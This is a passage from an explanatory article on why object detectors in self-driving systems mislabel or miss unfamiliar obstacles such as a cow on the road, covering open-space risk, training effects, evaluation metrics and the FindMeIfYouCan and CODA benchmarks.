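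### Labels that extend beyond the training data

A hypothetical classifier separates cars from pedestrians by a single feature, height divided by width. Cars in its training data have a ratio of about 0.5 and pedestrians about 2.5, and training puts the boundary halfway, at 1.5. If the raw score for "pedestrian" exceeds the one for "car" by four times the ratio's distance above the boundary, a typical pedestrian gets a confidence score of 0.98. A lamp post with a ratio of 20 is far beyond any pedestrian in the training data, but it is on the same side of the boundary, so the classifier labels it a pedestrian with a confidence score that equals 1 to more than 30 decimal places.

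Researchers call this problem open-space risk. *Class Anchor Clustering* (2021) defines it as the portion of the classification space that is labelled as known but lies far from the known training data. In the example, the "pedestrian" zone runs from 1.5 to infinity, although every training pedestrian might lie between 2 and 4.

A score threshold removes the wrong part of that zone. If the classifier rejects scores below 0.9, it rejects ratios between about 0.95 and 2.05, where cars and pedestrians are hard to tell apart, but still accepts the lamp post. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) similarly found that rejecting inputs with low softmax scores helped real networks somewhat but did not meet the formal definition of open-set recognition. Dhamija and colleagues add that neither a background class nor separate yes-or-no scores put a bound on open-space risk.

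Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that a whole family of neural networks behaves like this, in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU is a simple function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Many image networks, including the usual versions of Faster R-CNN, consist mainly of ReLUs and linear operations (multiplying by weights and adding). The proof takes an input x, multiplies it by a growing number α, and follows what happens to the scores:

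1. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within one region, every ReLU is either on or off, so each raw score is a linear function of the input plus a constant.
2. As α grows, the input αx moves outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line cannot leave one and come back to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves.
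3. In that last region, the raw score of each class is α times a fixed slope, plus a constant. The class with the steepest slope pulls ahead of the others, and its lead keeps growing with α.
4. Softmax depends on the lead, so the confidence score of that class approaches 1.

For example, with two classes and a lead of 0.1 × α, the confidence score is 0.73 at α = 10, 0.993 at α = 50 and 0.99995 at α = 100. The proof holds for almost every starting input, provided that no two classes have exactly the same weights in a region. As it stands, it does not cover transformer detectors, because their attention layers multiply parts of the input with each other, so they are not linear within regions.

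Other kinds of classifier avoid this problem. Radial basis function networks, for example, score an input by its distance from stored training examples. Hein and colleagues proved that these networks assign nearly equal confidence to all classes when the input is far from all of those examples.

### Whether a cow is far from the training data

The proof probably explains little of the cow's score, because it needs inputs that can grow without limit, and pixel values have a maximum. Hein and colleagues say that the theorem does not directly apply to images. A picture of a cow has the same range of pixel values as any other road picture, and brightening a picture of an empty road would not produce it.

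They also scaled random noise and tested it on networks trained on four collections of small pictures. The median factor needed for 99.9% confidence ranged from 1.5 to 28 across the collections. Most of the scaled inputs were no longer valid images, but when the researchers forced them back into the valid range, more than 98% still got a confidence score above 0.95. Very high confidence is therefore possible with ordinary pixel values, although these pictures were still harsh noise, unlike a camera image of a cow.

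Unfamiliar objects may instead produce smaller features inside the network. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* tested a network for handwritten digits on Devanagari characters and observed that unknown samples often had features of smaller magnitude than known ones. Smaller features tend to bring the raw scores closer together, which lowers the confidence. For example, halving the cow's five raw scores would lower the confidence for "cyclist" from 0.67 to 0.43.

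Hein and colleagues' results on real but unrelated pictures are more useful here. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Its highest class score averaged 0.95 on CIFAR-10 test pictures, 0.80 on pictures of house numbers and 0.76 on CIFAR-100, a collection with a hundred other classes. If the network were equally confident in all ten classes, each would score 0.10. The scores on the unrelated pictures are therefore much too high, though well short of the near-certainty proved for inputs far from the training data.

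The researchers then trained the network to give low confidence on noise. Its average confidence fell from 0.83 to 0.10 on noise and from 0.80 to 0.26 on house numbers, but stayed at 0.76 on CIFAR-100. This is good evidence that overconfidence on inputs far from the training data is largely a separate problem from overconfidence on photographs that look similar to the training data. A cow on a road is an example of the second problem.

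### Resemblance to listed classes

A cow is near the training data in that it shares features with listed classes. Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis (2022) generalises this idea, holding that networks recognise unknown objects mainly by the absence of familiar features, and hardly at all by the presence of new ones. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) supports the hypothesis with experiments in which resized pictures of unknown objects were harder to reject than pictures in which cropping had broken up the objects' shapes. If the hypothesis is right, a cow's legs and dark outline against the road count towards "pedestrian" or "cyclist", while its horns and udder barely count against those labels.

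In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) suggest that this happens because training assigns small weights to some features, which helps the network tell the listed classes apart but discards information that could separate known objects from unknown ones. No listed class has horns, so a feature that responds to horns would probably have little effect on any raw score.

Lee and colleagues found signs of this loss inside detectors. At several layers, they measured how well an object's distance from the listed classes separated listed objects from unlisted ones, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 50 is no better than guessing. In Faster R-CNN trained on PASCAL VOC, the score was 93 at the end of the general-purpose part of the network and 65 just before the raw scores. In Deformable DETR, it fell from 93 to 49. The drop was smaller for versions trained on BDD100K (from 96 to 87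 and from 94 to 88). Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the later layers may keep some of the information in a form that distance does not pick up.

An object's surroundings can also contribute to a wrong label. Wu and colleagues sorted the wrong labels that remained after they retrained a YOLO detector and added a filter for unknown objects. Some objects looked like a listed class, such as a white tiger cub that was labelled a cat. Others had a familiar outline, such as a bear sculpture in clothes that was labelled a person. In a third group, the background seemed to decide the label, as when a monkey on green grass was labelled a bird and an offshore drilling platform was labelled a boat. Maps of which parts of the picture contributed most to a detection fit this reading, since many false "bird" detections drew on the vegetation. This suggests that a driving system's label for a cow may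 depend partly on whether the cow stands on a crossing or in a field.

In the best-known examples, from 2020, Dhamija and colleagues tested detectors trained on the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC on a picture with elephants, which are not among those classes. Faster R-CNN output the label "cow" with a score of 0.96 and "horse" with 0.93, and RetinaNet output "cow" with 0.77. Faster R-CNN's two labels must have come from different candidate regions, because the softmax scores for one region cannot add up to more than 1. *Expanding Low Density Latent Regions for Open Set Object Detection* (2022) showed Faster R-CNN confidently labelling a zebra as a horse.

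Newer tests show the same error. In Lee and colleagues' 2026 paper, Faster R-CNN labels a giraffe as a horse with a score of 0.96. That detector's design is more than ten years old, but newer detectors make this mistake too. Wu and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN, YOLOv10 and the transformer detector RT-DETR, and all three reported listed objects in pictures chosen to contain none. Versions trained on BDD100K labelled horses, cattle and monkeys as pedestrians. The researchers had filtered out pictures with people in them, so riders should explain few of the pedestrian labels on horses. In a picture of sheep, YOLOv10 reported several listed objects with scores of up to 0.78.

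A score of 0.96 is unusually high, however. When YOLOv10 falsely detected unlisted objects similar to its training classes, the average score was 0.46, and the threshold for keeping a detection was 0.25. Many wrong labels are therefore only moderately confident, and pass because the threshold is low enough to keep unclear views of listed objects. Montoya and colleagues found that detectors mislabel unlisted objects more often when those objects resemble a listed class.

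### Why calibration does not help

A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that about 70% of the boxes with a score of 0.7 are correct. Neural networks are often overconfident, even about listed classes. Developers can correct this with temperature scaling. They divide every raw score by the same number T, which they choose using labelled pictures the network did not train on.

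With T = 2, the cow's score falls from 0.67 to 0.43, below the threshold of 0.5. The scores of real cyclists fall too, so the developer would have to lower the threshold to keep them. If a half-hidden cyclist happens to produce the same five raw scores as the cow, neither temperature scaling nor any other adjustment that uses only those scores can separate the two. Temperature scaling also doesn't help with the remote inputs in Hein and colleagues' proof, because α only has to be about T times larger to reach the same confidence.

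Calibration also depends on which objects appear in the calibration pictures. Suppose those pictures contain 100 boxes labelled "cyclist" with scores near 0.67, and 67 of them are real cyclists, so the score is perfectly calibrated. If the car moves to a farming area where the detector produces 100 similar boxes plus 50 around cows, all with the same label and score, only 67 of the 150 are cyclists, or 45%. The score is now too high because the calibration pictures contained no cows. Correcting it would require knowing how often unlisted objects appear and what scores they get, which nobody can measure in advance for every kind of object.

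The developer can still raise the threshold to 0.7. That removes the false cyclist detection, but it also removes any real cyclists scored at 0.67, and the car receives no report that anything is standing in the lane.

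## How an unfamiliar object disappears from the output

Suppose the four-class detector processes another picture of a cow and computes the same raw scores as before, except that background gets 4.5 instead of 1.5. Softmax now gives a very different result:

| Class | Raw score | Confidence with background at 1.5 | Confidence with background at 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 3.5 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
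| Pedestrian | 2.0 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Background | 1.5 or 4.5 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| Car | 1.0 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Truck | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the detector discards the box and outputs nothing where the cow is standing, even though the raw score for "cyclist" is still 3.5.

The threshold determines which of the two errors occurs. At 0.2 the detector reports both cows as cyclists, and at 0.7 it drops both. At 0.5 it mislabels the first cow and drops the second. Moving the threshold to reduce one error therefore increases the other.

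### Where the object can be lost

In Faster R-CNN, the cow first needs a candidate region. The first stage ranks regions by objectness and passes on at most 300, so a cow whose best region ranks 301st gets no class scores. When two regions have an IoU above 0.7, the first stage also deletes the lower-scoring one, whatever it contains. A calf right behind a farmer could lose its region this way. *Self-Trained Proposal Networks for the Open World* (Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues, 2022) points out that later stages cannot recover a lost object because they process only the regions they receive. The detector's output does not include the objectness scores.

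In the second stage, a high background score leaves little of the total for the class scores, so the threshold removes the box. The threshold can also remove a box without a high background score if several listed classes share the total. For example, raw scores of 2.0 for "cyclist" and "pedestrian" and 1.0 for everything else give those two classes 0.32 each. A developer can find the removed boxes by saving the detector's output from before the threshold, but an ordinary log contains only the boxes that passed. Montoya and colleagues note that add-on filters that look for unknown objects usually start from the boxes that passed, so they miss the object too.

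Non-maximum suppression can delete a box that has passed the threshold. Suppose the detector labels a cow, seen from behind, "cyclist" with a score of 0.67, and a real cyclist beside it scores 0.90. If the boxes are the same size and offset by a quarter of their width, their IoU is 0.6. With a limit of 0.5, the detector treats the cow's box as a duplicate of the cyclist's and deletes it. The log then shows only the real cyclist. This is probably the least harmful of the losses, because a box remains in nearly the same place.

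The tracker can miss the cow even when the detector reports it. Trackers commonly wait for several matching detections before they start a track, which filters out false alarms that last a single frame. Suppose a tracker needs three in a row at ten frames per second. If the detector reports an object in 90% of frames, the tracker needs about four frames on average to start a track. If the detector reports the cow in only 40% of frames, the average is 24 frames, and a car at 72 km/h covers almost 50 metres in that time. This calculation treats frames as independent, but real misses tend to cluster because consecutive pictures are similar. A label that switches between "cyclist" and "pedestrian" can also delay a track if the tracker's matching limits depend on the class. Until a track starts, the planner receives no object, although the detector's log may contain the isolated detections.

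*Learning to Detect Every Thing in an Open World* (2021) shows how much a detector can lose between its two stages. The researchers trained Mask R-CNN, a version of Faster R-CNN that also outlines objects, on 20 of COCO's 80 classes and tested it on the other 60. They measured average recall (AR), the share of objects found with a fixed number of boxes per picture, averaged over IoU requirements from 0.5 to 0.95. With 100 boxes per picture, AR was 22.9% for the candidate regions and 10.9% for the final boxes. Some of the shortfall comes from badly placed boxes, since the final figure was 19.1% when an IoU of 0.5 was enough.

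Raising the score threshold from zero to just 0.01 removed many of the unseen objects from the output. Allowing 100 final boxes instead of 50 raised average recall (AR) only from 10.8% to 10.9%, which suggests that the detector had few boxes left to add.

### How training teaches the detector to ignore objects

When matching anchors to labelled boxes for the first stage of Faster R-CNN, Ren and colleagues count an anchor as a non-object if its IoU with every labelled box is below 0.3. They always count the anchor that best fits a labelled box as an object, even if its IoU is below the usual threshold of 0.7.

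Suppose a training picture shows a labelled car on the road and an unlabelled cow in a field. An anchor that fits the cow perfectly has an IoU of 0 with the car, so the rule marks it as a non-object, just like an anchor on the sky. Training on this picture therefore explicitly teaches the detector to ignore cows.

The loss function determines how strong this correction is. If s is the anchor's raw objectness score and p the resulting probability of an object, the penalty for a non-object is −log(1 − p). Its gradient with respect to s is p, which is always positive. Training moves s against the gradient, so it lowers s, and more strongly when p is high. A network that gives the cow a probability of 0.9 therefore gets a correction nine times as strong as one that gives it 0.1. For an anchor on a labelled object, the gradient is p − 1, which is negative, so training raises s.

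Ren and colleagues train on 256 random anchors from a picture in each step. At most half are labelled as objects, and the rest are labelled as non-objects. In a picture with one labelled car, nearly all 256 are non-objects. If 200 of the picture's roughly 20,000 anchors lie on an unlabelled cow, a typical step would include two or three of them as non-objects.

The second stage can also be trained to treat an unlabeled cow as background. The gradient for each raw score is the confidence score minus the target, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With the cow's first set of scores and "background" as the correct class, the gradient is −0.91 for background and 0.67 for "cyclist". Training therefore raises the background score and lowers the "cyclist" score more than any other. If a single step subtracted each gradient from its raw score, the confidence for "cyclist" would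 fall from 0.67 to 0.44. Real steps are much smaller and change the network's weights, but many of them could raise a cow's background score from 1.5 to 4.5.

Girshick's original version of this stage partly avoided the problem because its background examples had to overlap a labelled object slightly, so a cow standing alone would not be among them. *Learning to Detect Every Thing in an Open World* describes the more recent practice of treating every region with an IoU below 0.5 as background.

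The same paper uses the term "hidden objects" for things that are visible but unlabelled, either because they belong to no listed class or because annotators overlooked them. COCO has many, despite its 80 classes. In road data, even some labelled objects are left out of training, such as the animals and debris that nuScenes annotates but excludes from its detection task. A detector trained on that task will normally learn to treat them as background, unless the developer masks out those regions.

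### Training without a background class

Kim, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Open-World Object Proposals without Learning to Classify*, tested whether a detector finds more unfamiliar objects if it never learns to separate objects from background. Their Object Localization Network (OLN) has the same two stages as Faster R-CNN, but each stage predicts how well a region fits an object. The first estimates how close the region is to the object's centre, and the second estimates the IoU between the box and the object. The final score is the square root of the product of the two estimates, so 0.8 and 0.6 give 0.69.

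The first stage learns its fit score only from anchors that have an IoU above 0.3 with a labelled object. The anchors around an unlabelled cow in a field do not meet this threshold, so the cow does not affect the score.

Kim and colleagues trained the Object Localization Network (OLN) and several other detectors on 20 COCO classes and measured average recall on the 60 unseen ones. They did not count boxes on objects from the training classes towards the limit of 10 or 100 boxes per image.

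| Method | AR with 10 boxes | AR with 100 boxes |
|---|---|---|
| First stage of Faster R-CNN | 7.4% | 20.0% |
| MCG, which uses hand-designed rules | 10.4% | 24.9% |
| Faster R-CNN with a single "object" class | 11.7% | 25.5% |
| The same, with unseen objects kept out of the background examples | 13.3% | 28.7% |
| OLN | 17.7% | 32.7% |

The first stage of Faster R-CNN did worse than MCG, an older method that does not learn objects from labelled boxes. This is good evidence that learned objectness is biased towards the training classes. The visual examples also support this, since a class-agnostic Mask R-CNN missed a refrigerator and giraffes that dominated their pictures.

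In the fourth row of the table, keeping the unseen objects out of the background examples raised AR by 3.2 points, a little under half of OLN's 7.2-point advantage over ordinary Faster R-CNN. So unlabelled objects in the training pictures explain only part of the difference. Kim and colleagues attribute the rest to the object-or-background classifier, which overfits to the training classes. When they added a classifier to OLN's second stage, AR with 100 boxes fell from 32.7% to 27.3%, and with classifiers in both stages it was 26.5%. Simply reducing the number of background examples shown to Faster R-CNN, from 128 per step to one, lowered its AR to 21.8%.

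In these tests, the second stage of Faster R-CNN raised recall from 20.0% to 25.5%, but in *Learning to Detect Every Thing in an Open World*, the second stage of Mask R-CNN cut recall by more than half. The most likely reason is that Mask R-CNN kept its 20 separate classes and a default threshold of 0.05, while Kim and colleagues ranked boxes by a single object score. If so, the detector misses more unfamiliar objects because of the class scores and the threshold than because of the second stage's boxes.

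Recall doesn't fall when a detector draws boxes around nothing, so Kim and colleagues also labelled every object in 109 frames from videos of robots handling objects in bins. Average precision, which false boxes do lower, was 10.7% for Faster R-CNN and 24.6% for OLN. OLN's errors included reporting the handle and head of a brush as two objects.

Later researchers confirmed the gain but found limits to it. Inkawhich and colleagues found that OLN's AR on unseen objects was 8.8 points higher than Faster R-CNN's after training on 40 varied classes, but only 2.9 points higher after training on animal classes alone. That is discouraging for driving, where class lists consist mostly of vehicles and people. OLN also ranked known objects less well. With 40 training classes and 10 boxes per picture, its AR on those classes was 34.6%, against 41.4% for Faster R-CNN. Konan, Liang and Yin (2022), in *Extending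 One-Stage Detection with Open-World Proposals*, similarly report that finding objects without regard to class makes classification much worse when one model does both.

Other researchers kept the background examples but tried to keep objects out of them. The method in *Learning to Detect Every Thing in an Open World* cuts out the labelled objects and pastes them onto a background made by greatly enlarging a small patch of the same picture, which is unlikely to contain other objects. This raised AR on the 60 unseen classes from 10.9% to 30.8%.

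The improvement was smaller on roads. The researchers trained on eight classes from Cityscapes, a collection of street pictures, and tested on 35 classes from another, Mapillary Vistas. The share of objects found at an IoU of 0.5 rose from 20.2% to 28.0%. In one picture, the improved detector found a baby carriage but missed a dog, probably because none of the eight classes resembles a dog.

Singh, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Open-World Object Localization by Discovering Background*, instead looked for patches that recur across many pictures, such as sky, grass and concrete, and used only those as background. AR on the 60 unseen classes was 37.5%, against 33.2% for OLN and 27.3% for Faster R-CNN in the same test. A Faster R-CNN that was also trained with labels for the unseen classes reached 52.6%. The best of these methods therefore closed about 40% of the gap between the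 two Faster R-CNN detectors.

Transformer detectors have not solved this problem. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) present a transformer detector for unknown objects in *UN-DETR*. They explain that objectness for unknown objects still comes mostly from known classes, and that earlier methods often confuse unknown objects with background.

### The familiarity hypothesis

Detectors can also miss objects that never appeared in their training pictures, labelled or not. Dietterich and Guyer (2022) offer an explanation in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that covers these objects too. They studied image classifiers that flag a picture as new when no class gets a high raw score, and argue that the scores are low because the picture lacks familiar features.

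A raw score is roughly a weighted sum of features, each of which responds to some pattern in the picture. An invented "cyclist" score shows what the hypothesis implies for a detector:

| Feature | Weight for "cyclist" | Cyclist | Cow from behind | Mattress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Narrow upright outline | 2.0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Wheels | 2.0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Helmet | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
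| Horns | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Raw score | | 6.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 |

The cow gets a raw "cyclist" score of 3.5 because it has legs and the right outline, and its horns don't affect the score. With the other raw scores from the first calculation, the detector labels it "cyclist" with a confidence of 0.67. The mattress gets only 1.0. If its other three classes score 0.5 each and background stays at 1.5, its confidence for "cyclist" is 0.22, so the detector drops it even without a higher background score. Under the hypothesis, the detector should therefore mislabel objects that resemble a listed class and drop objects that resemble none.

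Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, tested it on all ten, and counted the features that each picture strongly activated. The average was about ten for pictures from known classes and about six for pictures from new ones.

They then tested which features lower the score. Using a network trained on eight classes from PASCAL VOC, they blurred the main object in each picture of a known class and recorded which features changed. This separated features that respond to an object's presence from those that respond to its absence. Across 857 pictures of new classes, weak responses from features that normally support a class explained almost all the variation in how new a picture seemed. In the picture with the lowest top score, these weak responses accounted for 83% of the drop in score. In the pictures that seemed least new, where a wrong label is most likely,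 the same features responded more strongly than they did on average for known objects.

The hypothesis also led to three predictions, which Dietterich and Guyer tested with a measure on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect separation of known from new:

- The highest raw score should detect new objects better than a distance measure that gives weight to every feature. On CIFAR-10 the results were 0.88 and 0.60.
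- Hiding a known object should make it seem new. When the researchers blurred the known objects, the separation fell from 0.67 to 0.54.
- Training on extra classes should help, because the network learns more specific features. Adding 80 classes to a network with ten raised the result from 0.76 to 0.89, even though the new test objects belonged to none of the 90.

On the road, a low score does not necessarily mean that an object is unfamiliar. A cyclist half hidden by a parked van can also score low, because few familiar features are visible.

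These tests all used classifiers, which don't have to find the object first. The best evidence for detectors comes from Montoya and colleagues, who compared unknown objects with different degrees of similarity to the listed classes. Similar objects were easier for detectors to locate than dissimilar ones, but were also mislabelled more often. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls the confident confusion of similar classes the "familiarity trap".

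The per-class results in *Learning to Detect Every Thing in an Open World* fit the same pattern. After training on 20 classes that include dogs, horses and cows, Mask R-CNN had an AR of 78.6% for bears and 28.6% for elephants, but 0.4% for carrots and 1.2% for skis. Similarity to the training classes could explain these differences, but so could size and shape, since carrots and skis are small or thin. The paper also suggests that AR may be high for bears because the training pictures contained no unlabelled bears.

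That caveat also applies to the cow. If the training pictures contained no cows, the detector is likely to mislabel it because it resembles listed classes. If they contained many unlabelled cows, the detector may have learned to treat cows as background and would then fail to report the cow despite the resemblance. A developer who adds thousands of rural pictures without labelling the cattle could therefore see fewer cows reported as cyclists and wrongly conclude that the detector had improved.

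## How often detectors mislabel or miss unfamiliar objects

To find out whether a detector has improved, a developer has to count both mislabeled and missed objects on the same test pictures. Suppose these pictures contain 100 unfamiliar objects, and the detector has an add-on filter that relabels any reported box as "unknown" if it looks unlike the listed classes. The detector puts boxes around 30 of the objects and misses the other 70. The filter marks ten of the 30 as unknown and leaves the other 20 with a listed name such as "pedestrian". It also marks as unknown ten boxes that contain only shadows or tarmac. Elsewhere in the test, the detector reports 400 boxes with listed names, and 360 of them are correct.

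| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute open-set error | Number of unfamiliar objects reported as a listed class | 20 |
| Normalised open-set error | The same number divided by all unfamiliar objects | 20/100 = 20% |
| Wilderness impact | The same number divided by the other boxes with listed names | 20/400 = 5% |
| Unknown recall | Unfamiliar objects marked as unknown, divided by all unfamiliar objects | 10/100 = 10% |
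| Unknown precision | Correct "unknown" boxes divided by all "unknown" boxes | 10/20 = 50% |

The share of dropped objects can be calculated from two of these figures. Every unfamiliar object is mislabelled, marked as unknown or dropped, so the dropped share is 100% − 20% − 10% = 70%. Montoya and colleagues introduced the normalised error because the absolute error depends on how many unfamiliar objects a test contains. They count an object as found only if a box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with it, so their dropped objects include some with a badly placed box.

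Wilderness impact measures how much unfamiliar objects reduce precision on the listed classes. Without them, the precision in the example is 360/400, or 0.90. With the 20 wrong labels, it is 360/420, or 0.857. Dividing 0.90 by 0.857 gives 1.05, so the wilderness impact is 5%. This figure also depends on how many listed objects are in the pictures. With twice as many ordinary cars in the test, it would be about half as large, even if the detector still mislabeled the cow as often.

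The threshold also affects all five measures. *Beyond Known Objects* (Zhang, Lu and Betz, 2026) calculates wilderness impact at the threshold where the detector finds 80% of the listed objects, which makes detectors easier to compare. But researchers usually calculate absolute open-set error and unknown recall at one fixed threshold. *Open-set object detection* (Ammar, Kiselov and colleagues, 2024) objects to this because scores from different detectors are not comparable.

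### Why AUROC and FPR95 miss dropped objects

Many papers on unfamiliar objects report two other measures from image classification. Both use the filter's score for how well each box fits the listed classes. Researchers run the detector on ordinary test pictures, treating every box as correct, and on pictures that contain only unfamiliar objects, where every box must be wrong.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random box from the ordinary pictures gets a higher score than a random box from the unfamiliar ones. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value of 1 means the scores separate the two groups perfectly. FPR95 is the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, and lower values are better. To calculate it, researchers set the filter so that 95% of the boxes from the ordinary pictures pass, then measure the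 share of boxes from the unfamiliar pictures that also pass.

In the worked example, the detector produced 40 boxes on unfamiliar objects, shadows and tarmac, and 20 of them passed the filter. If the filter was set in this way, FPR95 is 50%. Suppose another detector finds only three of the 100 objects and also draws a box on a patch of tarmac. Its filter marks the tarmac and one object as unknown and lets the other two objects through as pedestrians. Two of its four boxes pass, so its FPR95 is also 50%, even though it dropped 97 objects and the first detector dropped 70. A dropped object has no box to score, so it cannot affect FPR95 or AUROC.

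Montoya and colleagues examined the benchmark used in most research on filters that flag unfamiliar objects. It takes its unfamiliar objects from two large photo collections, COCO and Open Images. Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K's driving pictures made no predictions on 59% of the Open Images pictures and 45% of the COCO ones. Published AUROC figures for this detector on the Open Images set therefore cover only about 40% of the pictures. The version trained on PASCAL VOC made no predictions on 27% of the Open Images pictures and 36% of the COCO ones. The share of missed objects is probably higher than the share of pictures without predictions, because a picture with one predicted box can still contain several objects that the detector missed.

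### Near and far objects

The old benchmark's unfamiliar pictures were also supposed to contain no listed objects, but Montoya and colleagues found people or parts of people in 106 of them and dining tables in 142. "Person" and "dining table" are both PASCAL VOC classes, so the benchmark counted correct detections of people in these pictures as errors.

Their own benchmark, FindMeIfYouCan, has 7,767 pictures. They removed those with listed objects, checked the rest by hand and added new ones. They then sorted the pictures by how closely the objects resemble the classes on which the detector was trained:

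- Near objects resemble a PASCAL VOC class. Examples are zebras (horse), bears and foxes (dog), laptops (television) and beds (couch).
- Far objects are the other unfamiliar objects for a detector trained on PASCAL VOC.
- Farther objects are the ones shown to a detector trained on BDD100K, whose driving scenes look less like these photographs than the PASCAL VOC pictures do.

To check this order, they used CLIP, a network that converts pictures into lists of numbers so that similar pictures get similar lists. They tested Faster R-CNN, YOLOv8 and the transformer detector RT-DETR, each with several filters and the detection threshold that gave the best mean average precision on the listed classes.

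The appendix gives figures for every combination. Without a filter, a closed-set detector mislabels every unfamiliar object it finds, so the results for the filter that marked the fewest objects as unknown show roughly what the detector does by itself. For the COCO pictures, the table combines these results with the unknown recall of the best filter.

| Detector | Objects | Mislabelled without a filter | Dropped | Marked as unknown by the best filter |
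|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Near | 45% | 55% | 26% |
| | Far | 21% | 79% | 11% |
| | Farther | 5% | 95% | 4% |
| YOLOv8 | Near | 47% | 53% | 19% |
| | Far | 26% | 74% | 13% |
| | Farther | 6% | 94% | 5% |
| RT-DETR | Near | 24% | 76% | 23% |
| | Far | 8% | 92% | 7% |
| | Farther | 29% | 71% | 25% |

In every row, the detector dropped more than half of the unfamiliar objects, and better filters hardly changed this. With Faster R-CNN and near objects, for example, the dropped share stayed between 55% and 60% with every filter tested, while the share marked as unknown ranged from almost nothing to 26%.

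Averaged over the detectors, the filters marked about 14% of near objects as unknown. For farther objects, the average was about 3% for filters that use the class scores and about 9% for those that use features from inside the network. Much of that 9% comes from RT-DETR, since no filter exceeded 7% with either of the other designs. RT-DETR's 25% also came with many doubtful boxes. Only a third of its "unknown" boxes on these pictures matched a labelled object, and about one in eight did on the Open Images pictures. This may be because its best threshold for the listed classes let through more weak boxes.

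All three detectors found fewer far objects than near ones, which are more similar to the known classes. The pattern is reversed in image classification, where unfamiliar classes are harder to spot when they resemble known ones. Montoya and colleagues suggest that this is because a detector must first locate the object, which is easier when it resembles something the detector knows. Results for farther objects are harder to compare because the detector's training also changes. Faster R-CNN's mean average precision on its own test data was 49% after training on PASCAL VOC but 31% after training on BDD100K, so a weaker detector may explain some of the further drop in objects found.

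The benchmark also shows that AUROC can be misleading. On farther COCO objects, one filter for Faster R-CNN had an AUROC of 97% and an FPR95 of 16%, which would normally count as excellent, but it marked only 4% of the objects as unknown. On near objects, another filter had a worse AUROC (87%) and FPR95 (45%) but marked 26% as unknown.

The unfamiliar objects in these tests come from general photographs, so the figures are not estimates of how often a car would miss a cow. The driving-trained detectors had to find things such as camels and household objects in scenes unlike a road. A real obstacle might be easier to find because it stands on familiar tarmac, but at braking distance it looks much smaller than the main subject of a photograph, which makes it harder to find.

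### CODA

The best-known test for obstacles on real roads is CODA, which Li and colleagues published in 2022. Its 1,500 pictures come from three driving collections recorded in Germany, Singapore and China. They contain 5,937 labelled objects in 34 classes, including dogs and strollers. More than 90% of the objects fall outside the pedestrian, cyclist, car, truck, tram and tricycle classes, which are the six used in SODA10M, a Chinese driving dataset.

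Most of CODA's pictures came from a search of about a million scenes, in which an automatic step used lidar to propose objects and people then checked them. The automatic step discarded any object that overlapped a box from an existing detector for common classes, so a cow that the detector had labelled as a pedestrian was likely to be discarded. As a result, CODA probably contains too few of the objects that detectors mislabel and too many of those they miss, although annotators added some missing objects by hand.

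The main score doesn't depend on the label, so a stroller that the detector labels "cyclist" counts as found. The table gives the range of scores for six standard detectors, including Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and Deformable DETR.

| Training data | Average recall on the same dataset | Average recall on CODA | Best recall on CODA at an IoU of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SODA10M | 47–53% | 6–12% | 25% |
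| BDD100K | 40–44% | 9–13% | 23% |
| Waymo | 47–50% | 5–10% | 20% |

The best average recall was 12.8%, for RetinaNet trained on BDD100K. The detector found a larger share of the objects than that, because average recall counts an imprecise box as only a fraction of a detection. A box with an IoU of 0.62 meets three of the ten IoU requirements (0.50, 0.55 and 0.60), so that object adds only 0.3 to the count, although the box would probably be good enough for a car that needs to brake. With an IoU requirement of 0.5 alone, the same RetinaNet found 23% of the objects.

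Even an IoU threshold of 0.5 may be too strict. In the part of CODA that comes from the German collection, Faster R-CNN found 8% of the large objects at a threshold of 0.5 but 29% at 0.3. So in many apparent misses, the detector had drawn a box near the object, but it was too large, too small or off-centre.

However, the score counts boxes that a car might never use. When Li and colleagues allowed only ten boxes per picture, RetinaNet's average recall fell from 12.8% to 4.8%. The version trained on SODA10M produced an average of 86 boxes per picture, compared with 21 for Cascade R-CNN, a more accurate relative of Faster R-CNN. With ten boxes each, their results were almost the same (5.4% and 5.5%). RetinaNet's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from low-scoring boxes, many of which a vehicle's threshold would remove.

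The mix of objects also affects the result. Traffic cones and barriers make up a majority of the labelled objects because they are common on roads and often stand in long rows. A detector that learned to find cones could improve its score considerably without finding any dogs. BDD100K's class list also includes traffic signs, which CODA treats as a novel class. This may be one reason detectors trained on it generally did better.

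Li and colleagues reported recall rather than precision because they had labelled only the unusual objects, so correct detections of ordinary cars would have counted as false alarms. CODA therefore measures how often detectors miss unusual objects, but not how often false alarms would make a car brake unnecessarily.

The researchers also tested ORE, an early open-world detector, which can label an object "unknown" and learn new classes later. Its average recall across all objects was 8.3%, compared with 6.8% for Faster R-CNN trained on the same data. For novel classes, where the correct label was "unknown", ORE's average recall was only 3.4%, or 7.6% at an IoU of 0.5. ORE also did worse than Faster R-CNN on unusual examples of common classes (18.5% against 23.9%). These results are poor, especially since the researchers had calibrated ORE partly on CODA.

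### Newer tests on road pictures

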